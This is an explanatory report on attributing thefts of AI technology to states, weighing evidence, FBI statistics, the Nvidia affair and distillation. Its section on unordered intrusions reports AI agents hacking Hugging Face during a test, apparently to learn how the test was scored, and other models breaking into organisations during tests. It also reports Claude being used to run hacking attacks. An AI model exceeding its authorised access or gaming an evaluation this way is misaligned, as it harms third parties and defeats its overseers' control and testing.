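After discovering that a file was stolen or a run was sabotaged, a developer still has to work out who was responsible. This is called attribution, and it involves three separate questions: which machine or person did it, which organisation they worked for, and whose orders they followed. Investigators may be able to answer one but not the others. Google could show exactly which accounts Linwei Ding had used, but prosecutors couldn't prove that he meant to help China's government.

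### Attribution as a series of judgements

Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, argue that attribution is a matter of degree, though many people treat it as a technical problem that investigators either solve or fail to solve. They describe three levels of attribution. On the tactical level, analysts use logs and malware to work out how the intruder got in. On the operational level, they piece together the design of the whole attack and build a profile of the attacker. On the strategic level, officials judge who was responsible, why they did it and how to respond.

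Analysts usually become less certain as they move from the technical level to the political one, because they have less evidence and must assume more. They could reconstruct every line of a piece of malware and still not know the motive. They can also start at the political level, when an informant reveals an operation before anyone detects it, as Farewell did for the Soviet programme.

Rid and Buchanan add that the effort put into attribution depends on the damage, and that a company that sees no damage may barely investigate. This is a particular problem for AI developers, who may notice no loss when someone copies their weights.

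Healey (2012), in *Beyond Attribution*, thinks officials worry too much about identifying the attacking machine. He argues that "who is to blame?" can matter more to them than "who did it?", and that they should hold a nation responsible for major attacks launched from its territory or by its citizens. His ten-step scale of state responsibility rises from "state-prohibited", where the government tries to stop the attack, to "state-integrated", where government hackers and outsiders attack together.

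The three terms used so far for Chinese and other cases fit within this scale. Healey's "state-ignored" attacks are state-tolerated, his "state-encouraged" and "state-shaped" attacks are state-supported, and those that a government coordinates, orders or carries out itself are state-directed. The three terms don't cover his category for government hackers who act without permission. TaoSecurity's *Spectrum of State Responsibility* (2012), a blog post, recommended the scale nine months later but noted that nobody seemed to be using its terms. Officials and companies still prefer "state-sponsored" and "China-linked", which could mean almost any step on the scale.

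Healey's approach is useful for pressing a government to police its own hackers, but less so for testing Mahmood's claim of a coordinated campaign, because a government can deserve blame for ignoring thefts it never coordinated.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

| Evidence | What it can help establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, such as servers and accounts | Which machines took part, and whether one operator ran several attacks | Hackers rent or hijack servers, and strangers share resellers |
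| Tools, such as malware | A link to earlier attacks by a known group | Groups sell, leak and imitate tools |
| Payments | Who employed or rewarded the thief | A salary or grant may have nothing to do with the theft |
| Messages | Who asked for what, and when | Someone may forge them, or boast about orders they never received |
| Delivery of the goods | Who benefited | A buyer may not have ordered the theft |

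Infrastructure and tools mostly help investigators identify the machine and the organisation. To learn whose orders the thief followed, they usually need messages, ideally with evidence that the thief delivered what was requested. The case of Yuance Chen, Liren Lai's associate, has both. Mint reports that, according to the indictment and other court documents, the MSS gave Chen the job of recruiting US Navy employees. His wife photographed the names of recent recruits at a recruiting station in California, and the pictures went to the MSS. Chen and Lai both pleaded guilty.

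Attackers can also plant evidence that points to somebody else, which is called a false flag. In February 2018, malware disrupted the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Its code resembled North Korean tools, and North Korea had an obvious motive. But researchers at Kaspersky, a Russian security company, noticed that an identifying record in the file didn't match the rest of the code and had been copied from North Korean malware. In 2020, American prosecutors charged officers of Russian military intelligence with the attack. Russia denies carrying it out.

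A clue that is easy to plant is weak evidence that a state was behind an operation. Two years of payments are much harder to fake, and so is a conversation in which an intelligence officer asks better questions after each delivery of stolen material.

Contractors make it harder to show that a state ordered an intrusion, even when nobody plants false evidence. *Honing Cyber Attribution* describes how governments can hide their involvement by handing the work to people outside the state. In August 2026 the US Justice Department seized internet domains from a hacking group that the FBI calls QTFY. According to *Dark models* (Lee, 2026), the group worked for a company in Nanjing whose clients included the MSS and the Chinese military, and its targets included NASA and the US Senate. This client list shows that the state paid the company for something. But prosecutors say i-SOON sometimes broke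 in first and looked for a buyer later, so investigators would still need to connect a client to a particular intrusion. Beijing routinely denies sponsoring hackers.

### How much a clue should change the estimate

Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a government directed a theft. That is the same as odds of 1 to 4. When new evidence arrives, she estimates how many times more likely it would be if the government had directed the theft than if it hadn't, and multiplies the odds by that number:

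new odds = old odds × P(evidence | directed) / P(evidence | not directed)

If the evidence is twice as likely with state direction as without it, the odds become 2 to 4, a probability of 33 per cent. If she instead finds a message from an intelligence officer asking for the file, and thinks such a message is 50 times as likely with state direction as without it, the odds become 50 to 4, a probability of 93 per cent.

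| Starting probability | After evidence twice as likely | After evidence 50 times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 72% |
| 20% | 33% | 93% |
| 50% | 67% | 98% |

The starting figure is a guess, and the table shows that it matters a lot when the evidence is weak. Two people who start at 5 and 50 per cent will still disagree sharply after a weak clue, but much less after a strong one.

Accusers often cite a match between the stolen technology and China's national priorities, but this is weak evidence of state direction. AI is near the top of those priorities, so almost anything stolen from an AI developer will match. A freelance thief also wants something that Chinese investors and officials will pay for. If 95 per cent of state-directed thefts and 80 per cent of other thefts match, a match is only about 1.2 times as likely when the state directed the theft. It would raise the estimated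 probability of state direction from 20 per cent to about 23 per cent.

A match is stronger evidence of state direction if the thief took something obscure. If 30 per cent of directed thefts fit a particular gap in a state programme and only 3 per cent of other thefts do, the same calculation gives a 71 per cent probability that the theft was directed.

Weak clues can add up, but only if they are independent. Five independent clues, each twice as likely if a state directed the operation as if it did not, would raise the estimated probability of state direction from 20 per cent to 89 per cent. If all five come from the same leaked internet address, they count as one clue and should raise it only to 33 per cent.

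A thorough search that turns up no orders from a state should count in a suspect's favour. If investigators think there is a 20 per cent chance that a state directed a theft, and searching the thief's phone would reveal orders in half of all directed cases, then finding none lowers the estimate to 11 per cent. An accusation made before anyone has searched should not change the estimate.

### Where the known cases stand

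| Case | Place on the scale | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Yanjun Xu and GE Aviation | Directed | Conviction upheld on appeal; Xu was himself an MSS officer |
| Yuance Chen and Liren Lai | Directed | Guilty pleas |
| Ahmad Abouammo at Twitter | Directed | Conviction for acting as a Saudi agent |
| The Hainan hackers | Directed, alleged | An indictment that no court has tried |
| i-SOON | Directed for some jobs, supported for others, alleged | Leaked files and American charges |
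| ChatGPT accounts attacking data centres | Supported, alleged | OpenAI's belief that a contractor with provincial clients ran them |
| Distillation by Chinese companies | Tolerated, alleged | The joint American advisory |
| Xiaoqing Zheng at GE Power | Direction unproven | Conviction for conspiring to commit economic espionage; he sought state money |
| SweetSpecter's emails to OpenAI staff | Unproven | OpenAI's suspicion that the group is in China |
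| Linwei Ding at Google | Unproven | Theft convictions; acquittal on espionage |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI | Unproven | A wiretapping charge, which he denies, and Saudi contacts |

China has long denied accusations of espionage, and it defends distillation as a normal technique. The cases with the best proof of state direction concern jet engines, Navy recruits and Twitter users. No court has yet found that a government directed a theft from an AI developer. This may be because such thefts are rare, or because they are recent and hard to catch, but the table can't show which.

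### Courts, intelligence agencies and companies

An American criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the defence can challenge the evidence. A conviction is therefore the most reliable public source, but only for what the charge covers, and prosecutors often choose a charge that is easier to prove than spying. CBS News' *Feds accuse Chinese citizen of gathering intel in U.S* describes the case of Di Jin, who allegedly told the FBI that Chinese intelligence officers had directed her to collect information from four contacts in America and had rewarded her by helping her business in China. If true, the state both directed and rewarded her. But prosecutors charged her with acting as an unregistered foreign agent and making false statements, and the court papers don't specify what information, if any, she passed on. She has pleaded not guilty.

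Intelligence agencies don't need that much certainty. The American agencies' standard for written analysis defines "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80 per cent. If the September advisory on distillation follows that standard, "likely with Chinese government awareness" leaves a 20 to 45 per cent chance that the government was unaware. Analysts state separately how much confidence they have in their sources. Readers outside the government see neither the sources nor the arguments between analysts.

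Companies have no common standard for stating how confident they are in an attribution. When Anthropic reports "high confidence" that a Chinese developer ran certain accounts, readers can't convert that into a probability. The company may still have better evidence than any government, since it holds the logs, but claims in a blog post haven't been tested by cross-examination.

Holding a state responsible under international law requires showing more than most public accusations do. Under the usual rule, a private person's act counts as a state's own if the person acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States was not responsible for all the acts of the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, although it had financed, trained and armed them, because it had not controlled the particular operations. By that test,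 state support for a hacking company wouldn't by itself make all of the company's thefts acts of the state.

### The Nvidia affair

In late October 2026, The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials believed Alice Huang, a former executive at the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, was passing information to Beijing after growing close to Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia. The two are not related. Megaspeed bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's chips. The accusation came largely from unnamed officials. Outlook India's *Alice Huang Reportedly In Beijing As Megaspeed Confirms Her Exit* notes that the public has seen neither the intelligence records nor the information she allegedly passed on, and that Reuters could not verify the claim.

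Nvidia first said that Jensen Huang's meetings with her were "not unusual or unexpected", and China's foreign ministry called the reports baseless, according to ABC Audio's *Nvidia denies report that its CEO was allegedly targeted* (2026). In November Huang admitted to an affair with her and resigned. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reports that the board reinstated him 11 days later, after President Trump lobbied for him.

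On 24 November, officials from several intelligence agencies briefed congressional staff. According to CBS News' *Chinese intel may have surveilled Alice Huang amid affair with Nvidia CEO*, they said Alice Huang had been in contact with an MSS officer since at least spring 2025, but they had no indication that the MSS had specifically told her to collect information on Jensen Huang or that she had given it anything of significant value. The Wall Street Journal's *No Evidence China Orchestrated Jensen Huang’s Affair, Officials Brief Congress* adds that the MSS had approached her for information. The officials also called Kang Wei, whom acquaintances describe as her husband, an MSS asset.

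This is a much weaker accusation than the one in October. But according to ABP Live's *China Did Not Orchestrate Jensen Huang Affair For Spying*, the New York Times reported that the officials withheld some of the most sensitive material and didn't rule out that she passed intelligence after the affair began. Some officials think passing any information to China makes someone a spy. Others call her links circumstantial, because the Chinese authorities often compel business leaders to stay in touch with them. If most executives in her position would have had such contact, it is weak evidence of spying.

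CBS, The Wall Street Journal and The New York Times all relied on unnamed people for their accounts of the same briefing. Their agreement confirms what the officials said, but not that they were right.

Shum (2026), who did business in China for more than two decades, suspects in *Alice Huang* that Huang was mainly a commercial fixer standing in for investors who wanted to stay hidden. That would explain the obscure company and the huge chip orders without any spying, but a fixer can also answer an intelligence officer's questions. Nigel Inkster, a former director of operations at the British intelligence agency MI6, told Mint that nobody had offered solid evidence either way.

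By early December 2026, prosecutors had charged nobody with spying in the affair. Nobody has accused Jensen Huang of a crime over it, and he says he didn't think Alice Huang was a spy and doesn't believe he gave her sensitive information. AP's *Jensen Huang testifies publicly as the scrutiny of Nvidia deepens* reports that he told lawmakers he had sometimes left his phones and computers with her, but had no reason to think anyone had tampered with them. A forensic examination of the devices would be better evidence than his impression. Reuters has been unable to reach her, according to The Korea Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators* (2026).

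American prosecutors are separately investigating whether Megaspeed sent restricted chips to China, which the company denies. According to *Spies and silicon chips*, by Abbugao, Ng and colleagues, Singapore barred Alice Huang in February 2026 for giving inaccurate information about her role there, but laid no charges. Evidence of smuggling wouldn't show that she was spying. The case is unproven on the current public record.

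### Reasons to accuse and to stay silent

The Nvidia affair also shows why it helps to ask who gains from an accusation. The October reports were useful to officials who wanted tighter chip export controls, and the November briefing to a president who owns Nvidia shares and had just helped Jensen Huang get his job back. Neither interest shows that anyone lied, but readers can't judge the motives of an unnamed official.

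Governments accuse other states to warn potential victims, justify sanctions or deter the next attack. They may keep quiet to protect an informant or a trade deal, or because they do the same thing themselves. The Internet Governance Project's *Understanding transnational attribution* points out that private investigators often produce the technical evidence but may have no incentive to publish an accusation and no power to enforce consequences. A company with customers or factories in China has a clear reason to avoid naming Beijing, but an AI developer that wants export controls or fewer Chinese rivals has a reason to name it.

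Public accusations are a biased sample of the thefts. Accusing China serves an American developer's interests in Washington, whereas accusing an ally of spying might not, so the accusations probably exaggerate China's share somewhat.

### Hackers who use commercial models

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002, had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. The group broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in to make a few decisions, though it said that Claude sometimes invented results. China denied involvement.

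Several security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces that other defenders could look for on their networks. The report also didn't explain how Anthropic had connected the hackers to the Chinese state. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of frightening people with dubious studies to get open models regulated out of existence. He had an interest too, since Meta published such models. The missing evidence is a stronger objection than LeCun's. Anthropic could see the accounts and the prompts, which makes its description of the attack fairly credible, but outsiders can't examine the evidence for its claim about the state. GTG-1002 therefore counts as allegedly state-supported, and perhaps state-directed, since "state-sponsored" could mean either.

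AI weakens some evidence of who was behind an attack and strengthens other evidence. Analysts often recognise a group of hackers by their habits, such as favourite tricks and recurring spelling mistakes. If a model writes the code, it reflects the model's style instead, and two unrelated groups using the same model may look alike. But a hacker who uses a commercial model has to type out what he wants, and the company that runs it keeps a record. Investigators rarely get such a clear view of an attacker's aims, although the prompts show only what he told the model, not what his superiors told him.

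Hackers can avoid leaving those records with an American company by running an open model on their own machines. Lee describes an attack on Taiwanese government systems in July 2026, in which up to eight AI agents worked for four days and took more than 2,500 personnel records. Dream, the Israeli company that analysed it, couldn't tell which model the attackers had used. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that an AI agent had broken in but didn't name a culprit. Lee also argues that Chinese developers don't report criminal use of their models, so investigators lose a source of evidence when hackers switch to those models.

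### Intrusions that nobody ordered

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, intruders attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The company announced the breach on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that the intruders were probably its own AI agents, which had left a test of their hacking skills. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part. It thought their main aim was to learn how the test was scored.

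Before OpenAI's discovery, an investigator could reasonably have suspected a government, because the target was important to the AI industry and the attack looked like the work of a large, coordinated team. If she had first put the chance of state direction at 20 per cent, and thought such an attack five times as likely with it as without it, her estimate would have risen to 56 per cent. Now that she knows an AI company's test can produce a similar attack, the scale of an attack should perhaps change her estimate very little.

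In this case, both the machines and the organisation were OpenAI's, but nobody had ordered the attack. It was not an isolated case, as Anthropic disclosed in the same month that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. Investigators of a large intrusion should now ask the leading AI developers to check their logs before anyone accuses a state.

Healey's rule would work badly if stray agents attacked a target in another country. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company, the rule would have made the US government responsible for an attack no American official knew about. Chinese investigators would have traced the attack to a leading American developer and might well have assumed that the US government was behind it.

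The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, which could help in such a case. The US government could quickly say that the agents were American and that nobody had sent them. China would have little reason to believe this without seeing the developer's logs, and the developer might refuse to share them because they would reveal how its models work. The channel would help less with deliberate theft, since a government that denies spying in public will presumably also deny it through the channel.

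Levite, Lu and colleagues (2022), a group of American and Chinese specialists, warned that the two countries' different ideas about public attribution were damaging their relations. The governments could reduce the damage by agreeing in advance on what an accuser should hand over, such as the times of the attack and the IP addresses it came from. The accused government could then check these against a developer's records without making the records public.

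## Estimating how much happens and what it is worth

A claim about a campaign depends not only on who committed each theft but also on how many thefts there are and how much they help the state behind them. Officials and think tanks publish many figures on espionage, but hardly any of them count thefts of AI technology.

### From a theft to an arrest

A theft reaches the arrest figures only if the victim notices it, somebody reports it, and the FBI has the time and evidence to arrest someone within its reach:

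arrests = thefts × P(noticed) × P(reported, if noticed) × P(arrest, if reported)

Suppose there are 200 thefts a year. Companies notice a quarter of them and report half of those, and a fifth of the reports lead to an arrest, which makes five arrests. If better monitoring doubles the share that companies notice, arrests rise to ten even though the thieves are doing nothing differently. If the FBI moves half its agents to other work, arrests may fall while thefts increase.

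The first step fails easily because the victim still has the original file. NPR's *FBI's spy hunting squads hit with deep cuts* (2026) notes that a terrorist plot the FBI misses is likely to end in an explosion, whereas a missed theft continues. Victims who do notice may keep quiet to avoid lawsuits, worried customers and investors' questions about which secrets are left. OpenAI, for example, didn't tell the FBI about the 2023 breach of its employee forum.

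### The FBI's figures

On 18 November 2026, Christopher Raia, the FBI's deputy director, told a House committee that the bureau had made 75 China-related arrests under its current leadership, according to Outlook India. That is about 43 a year, counting from February 2025, when Kash Patel became director. Raia also said that all 55 field offices had open investigations into Chinese economic espionage, which could mean 55 investigations or several thousand. He gave totals of more than 167 counterintelligence and espionage arrests and nearly 499 "disruptions", but none of these figures is a count of convictions.

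"China-related" covers a lot besides technology. CBS News describes a Southern California estate agent accused of watching the Taiwanese president's son, and a student accused of photographing aircraft in Chicago. Both have pleaded not guilty, and neither case concerns AI.

Patel's figures are harder to interpret. Patel (2026), in *Statement of Kash Patel*, told a Senate subcommittee in May that counterintelligence arrests rose 42 per cent in 2025, but did not give the starting number. In July he claimed 113 arrests of foreign spies and a 53 per cent increase, and IBTimes UK's *US Facing New Threat Wave?* points out that he gave no period, method or baseline. If his 113 and Raia's 167 count the same thing, the FBI made about a third of the 167 arrests in roughly four months, but it is more likely that the two men used different categories.

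In May, Patel also listed the January verdict against Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, as the FBI's first AI-related economic espionage conviction. The judge threw out Ding's espionage convictions three months later.

NPR's five unnamed sources say the FBI has much less capacity to find spies than these figures suggest. They said many field offices had filled only 50 to 60 per cent of their counterintelligence squad posts because managers had moved people to violent crime and immigration. An FBI spokesperson replied, "This is false", and said the bureau had expanded its counterintelligence task forces to more than 1,500 people. Both accounts could be accurate, because the task forces include staff from other agencies and local police, while the sources were describing the FBI's own squads.

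Two other documents support the claim that priorities have shifted. The Bulwark reports that nearly a quarter of FBI agents had been reassigned to immigration enforcement, according to bureau data obtained by Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat. The budget request that Patel presented in May would give counterintelligence 154 of about 3,200 new positions and violent crime 686.

Arrests can rise even as capacity falls, because an agent who closes a case early adds to the total sooner than one who watches a suspect for three years to map a network. Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, told NPR that she would rather know how many networks the FBI had exposed and how many people the country had expelled. Patel did report 62 removals under the FBI's China programme.

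Congressional committees still repeat FBI figures from 2022. In January of that year, Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, said that the bureau had more than 2,000 investigations into Chinese attempts to steal information or technology, and that it opened a new case about every 12 hours. The House Homeland Security Committee (2025) repeated both figures. In July 2026, the House Intelligence Committee's *Chairman Crawford Opens Full Committee Hearing* (2026) repeated the 12-hour figure and gave a total of more than 5,000 active counterintelligence cases, half of them tied to China's government.

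If the FBI still opened a case every 12 hours, or 730 a year, its 43 China-related arrests a year would equal about 6 per cent of new cases. Some of the other cases will have ended in an expulsion or a quiet warning, and some suspects will have been innocent. An open case reflects a suspicion, so politicians who cite the totals as a measure of espionage are partly measuring the FBI's own activity.

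A December 2025 law requires the FBI to send congressional committees a yearly unclassified count of active and newly opened cases, with China's listed separately. The law doesn't require the FBI to publish the count or to separate technology theft from other spying.

### Public lists of cases

Researchers outside government have compiled their own lists, mainly from court records and news reports. CSIS's *Survey of Chinese-linked Espionage in the United States Since 2000* (2022) lists 152 publicly reported instances, and an updated edition lists 224. The Cato Institute (2021), a libertarian think tank, built a database of people identified as spies for any country between 1990 and 2019.

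| Source | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 224 reported instances of Chinese espionage against the United States since 2000 | Smuggling, more than 1,200 company lawsuits, American firms in China |
| Cato Institute | Identified spies and people who committed related crimes, including breaches of arms-export law | Anyone nobody identified |
| Outlook India, reporting Raia | 75 China-related arrests | Suspects abroad, expulsions, cases without an arrest |

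CSIS excludes most smuggling, but Cato includes people who broke export rules, so their totals would differ even for the same country and years. CSIS's updated survey also covers covert influence operations, which need not involve theft.

The Eastern Europe Studies Centre, a Lithuanian think tank, uses the CSIS list to argue that espionage is rising. Of the 224 instances, 31 per cent fell between 2000 and 2012 and 69 per cent came later, an increase from about five a year to 14. But the later period includes the China Initiative, when prosecutors were looking for such cases, and years of much greater press interest. Espionage may well have increased too, but we can't tell from the list by how much.

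Shares of prosecutions have the same weakness, because they cover only the cases that prosecutors chose to bring. The Department of Justice (2021) said that about 80 per cent of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and that around 60 per cent of trade secret cases had some link to China. Cato words its statistics more carefully, describing its figure for immigrants, about 1 in 2.2 million a year, as the chance of both committing such a crime and getting caught.

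### Estimating what nobody found

Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake, could in principle be used to estimate how many thefts occur. The biologists catch some fish, mark them, put them back and then catch a second batch. The share of the second batch that is marked is roughly the share of the lake's fish that they caught the first time.

Suppose a company finds 40 incidents on its systems in a year. The FBI, searching separately, finds 30 at the same company, and 12 incidents are on both lists. The company therefore found 12 of the FBI's 30, or 40 per cent. If it found 40 per cent of all incidents, the total is about 100:

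N = (40 × 30) / 12 = 100

The two lists together contain 58 different incidents, so about 42 of an estimated 100 remain undiscovered. With numbers this small, chance alone leaves a range of roughly 65 to 130 for the total.

The calculation assumes that appearing on one list doesn't affect an incident's chance of appearing on the other. Shared tips break that assumption. If the FBI tells the company about six cases on the FBI's list that the company had missed, the company's list grows to 46, the overlap grows to 18, and the estimate drops to 77, even though the number of thefts hasn't changed.

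Using different search methods usually raises the estimate. For example, 50 of the 100 incidents might involve copied files and 50 might involve recruited employees. If the company catches 60 per cent of the file thefts and 20 per cent of the recruits, while the FBI catches 10 per cent of the file thefts and 50 per cent of the recruits, they still find 40 and 30 incidents, but only eight appear on both lists.

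| Situation | Company's list | FBI's list | On both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent searches | 40 | 30 | 12 | 100 |
| The FBI tips off the company about six more | 46 | 30 | 18 | 77 |
| Each looks where the other doesn't | 40 | 30 | 8 | 150 |
| Ten of the company's 40 were false alarms, now removed | 30 | 30 | 12 | 75 |

Another error comes from careless thieves, who are easy for both the company and the FBI to find. This increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The method also misses any kind of theft that neither can detect, such as a researcher explaining a training method over dinner. Such thefts are probably the biggest gap in the estimate for AI developers.

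No developer has published a list of incidents that an outsider could match against the FBI's. Even with both lists, someone would have to decide whether to count a month of phishing emails as one incident or 200.

### Losses in the hundreds of billions

The most widely quoted estimate of the cost of intellectual property theft comes from the Commission on the Theft of American Intellectual Property, a private group led by former officials. In 2017 it estimated that this theft cost the American economy between $225 billion and $600 billion a year. Stolen trade secrets accounted for $180 billion to $540 billion of that, and counterfeit goods and pirated software accounted for the rest.

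The trade secret figure is 1 to 3 per cent of America's GDP. The commission took those percentages from a 2014 study by the accounting firm PwC and the Center for Responsible Enterprise and Trade. That study had no direct data on thefts, so it relied on estimates for other illicit activities, such as corruption, money laundering and drug trafficking. The result covers thieves from every country and does not give a separate figure for AI.

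Other large estimates also have weak origins. Mahmood quotes the description of Chinese economic espionage as "the greatest transfer of wealth in history". Keith Alexander, then director of the National Security Agency, used the phrase about cyber theft in 2012, citing losses of $250 billion a year and crediting the security company Symantec for the figure. ProPublica found that Symantec had taken the number from elsewhere. In 2010, Congress's Government Accountability Office asked the FBI about its estimate that counterfeiting cost $200 billion to $250 billion a year, and the FBI had no record of how the figure was calculated.

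William Evanina, a former head of American counterintelligence, told senators in 2021 that Chinese theft cost a family of four $4,000 to $6,000 a year. The United States has enough people for about 83 million families of four, so that comes to roughly $330 billion to $500 billion a year. The per-family figure looks like a national estimate divided by the population, so it shouldn't count as separate evidence.

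"Loss" is also hard to define when the owner keeps the original. For example, if an intelligence agency steals a model that cost $400 million to train and uses it only for hacking, the developer may lose no sales, though the public could suffer considerable harm. A rival company that obtained the model might save much of the $400 million, but only if it would otherwise have trained something similar. If that rival was seven months behind, the theft gives it such a model about seven months sooner. Adding these different quantities together would make little sense.

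### Coxon's "90%"

Jacob Coxon spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He said on a podcast that China already had spies at both companies. When asked how sure he was, he said "90%", according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, called the claim irresponsible. The Chinese government routinely denies spying on American companies.

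Coxon's number does not require many spies. Suppose each company has 5,000 employees, and each employee is equally likely to be a spy. An average of about three spies per company, or one employee in 1,700, would give a 90 per cent chance that both companies have at least one. At the rate in the earlier illustration, five spies in 5,000 employees, the chance would be nearly 99 per cent. The calculation does not cover whether such spies had reached anything important.

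How plausible the 90 per cent figure is also depends heavily on who counts as a spy. It may be reasonable if the word includes an engineer who once answered a few questions because officials had visited his parents, but it is much harder to defend if the word means trained agents who regularly send home training methods. Antena 3's account includes no case or observation to support the figure, and a pretraining researcher wouldn't normally see the security team's investigations.

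Triolo's reported objection is about the harm such a claim can do and doesn't show that the probability is too high. Many of the top AI researchers in the United States come from China, and a confident accusation that names no one casts suspicion on all of them.

Coxon also made a stronger claim, that China could hack the companies and take their advances whenever it liked, so an American lead was worth little. The chance that a few spies exist gives this claim almost no support, and Chinese developers' efforts to collect Claude's answers count against it.

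### The seven-month lag

Mahmood argues that the gap between American and Chinese models shows copying, but his argument depends on the gap being steady. He thinks a steady gap fits a cycle in which Chinese developers wait for a new American model, collect its answers, train on them and publish the result. Without distillation, he says, the American lead might be far larger than seven months.

The seven-month figure matches a calculation by Epoch AI, which combines many tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. At the start of 2026, Epoch reported that the best Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The gap varied too much to call it steady, although Mahmood's claim covers only the period since early 2025. Epoch's September 2026 figures show the leading score rising by about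 14 points a year, so a seven-month gap equals about eight points.

Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, argued in September that China could never overtake America by distilling its models, just as a pupil who copies a classmate's homework can't get a higher mark. David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told a House committee in June that distillation let Chinese firms "leapfrog" years of research, according to Mangalorean's *US warns China stealing AI secrets*. They could both be right only if Chinese developers would be years behind without distillation, and nobody has measured how far behind they would be.

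Several other explanations also predict a gap of some months.

Published research can help a rival catch up without theft. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it hid the model's reasoning but said publicly that reinforcement learning could produce a strong reasoner. DeepSeek released R1 four months later, with a paper describing how it trained the model. In 2025 DeepSeek told reviewers at the journal *Nature* that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, though the web pages used to train its base model contained some AI-written text. OpenAI disputes DeepSeek's innocence. Still, a capable team that knows a result is possible can skip many failed experiments without collecting any of the other model's answers.

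Chinese developers can also study and adapt models whose weights Western companies have published, and they have a large supply of talent at home. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of about 200 DeepSeek researchers had studied and worked only in China.

A developer with fewer chips can match a rival's model months later without copying it, because training methods keep getting more efficient. Epoch estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At that rate, a developer that knew the same methods as its rival but had half the computing power for its best training run would reach the same level about eight months later.

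This calculation can also support Mahmood's argument. If China's best run had only a fifth of the computing power, the expected delay would be about 19 months. Distillation could explain why the real delay is shorter, but so could smuggled chips, computing power rented abroad, more efficient training, or a decision to put a larger share of the available chips into one run.

Differences between skills don't show how much distillation has helped Chinese models. CNAS notes that these models come closer to American ones on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, than on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Programming skill may be easier to distil, but Chinese companies may also have chosen to work on what customers pay for. Memorisation is a third possibility, since OpenAI reported in February 2026 that leading models had been trained on some of the SWE-bench problems.

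A better test would use American models that customers can't use. If Chinese developers match a new skill on the usual schedule while the model is still private, distillation can't be the reason. If they match it only after the model goes on sale, dependence on the American model becomes more plausible, particularly if its developer had published nothing about its methods.

### What distillation adds

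Distillation can greatly improve a student model. In 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on just 1,000 questions with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models. Before the fine-tuning, the Qwen model solved eight of the 30 problems in a mathematics competition. Afterwards it solved 15, and 17 when the researchers also made it think for longer.

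Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested whether such gains came from new abilities or only better use of old ones by giving models many attempts at each problem. Models trained with reinforcement learning succeeded more often on the first try, but with enough attempts the original models solved at least as many problems. Distilled models solved some problems that the originals could not. Distillation may therefore add abilities that a developer's own reinforcement learning doesn't, at least at the scale the team tested.

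But the most capable model is not always the best teacher. Etash Guha and colleagues found in 2025 that QwQ-32B, an open model from Alibaba, taught a small student better than DeepSeek's R1, although R1 scored higher on the tests. If that holds for larger models, a Chinese developer cut off from American teachers could get some of the same benefit from Chinese ones. Those teachers may have learned from American models earlier, as CNAS points out, which makes the American contribution even harder to isolate.

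These experiments used small student models that had little or no previous training in long reasoning. A leading Chinese developer already has a strong reasoning model, so another million answers from Claude would probably help it less. Nobody has published a measurement of the effect on a model of that kind.

CNAS doesn't estimate the gain either. It says that measuring it would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, and that analysts have neither the starting model nor the data. The training runs would also cost hundreds of millions of dollars. CNAS instead infers a benefit from the companies' behaviour, since putting so much effort into distillation would be "a remarkable strategic error" if it didn't help.

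That inference is sound, but it establishes only a low minimum value. At the prices calculated earlier, the 16 million exchanges reported in February cost between $600,000 and $10 million. A company that spends hundreds of millions on a model would pay that for a small improvement.

CNAS also cites Wang Xiang, a Fudan University researcher who said that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts", and it notes that few firms in China sell expert-written training data. Both points suggest that distillation matters to Chinese developers, but they don't show whether it saves them three weeks or a year.

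Months saved would be the most useful unit for measuring what distillation is worth. If an experiment showed that distilled data added four points to a Chinese model's score on Epoch's index, that gain would equal about three and a half months of progress at the current rate. Without the distilled data, a seven-month lag would have been ten or eleven months.

### Data that would settle it

Developers could report thefts and attempts in confidence to a body that doesn't punish them or publish their names. Aviation has had something similar since 1976, when NASA began collecting pilots' reports of near misses and removing identifying details. The body for AI could match developers' reports with the FBI's cases to allow a capture-recapture estimate. It would need to record who tipped off whom, and to keep the original reports so that researchers could remove false alarms later.

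Everyone would also have to count incidents the same way. The campaigns that Anthropic reported in February could count as three incidents, one for each company, or about 24,000, one for each fraudulent account. A workable reporting form would record the campaign, the number of accounts, what the attacker obtained and how sure the developer is about who did it. It should record failed attempts separately, since a rise in those may only mean that the filters have improved.

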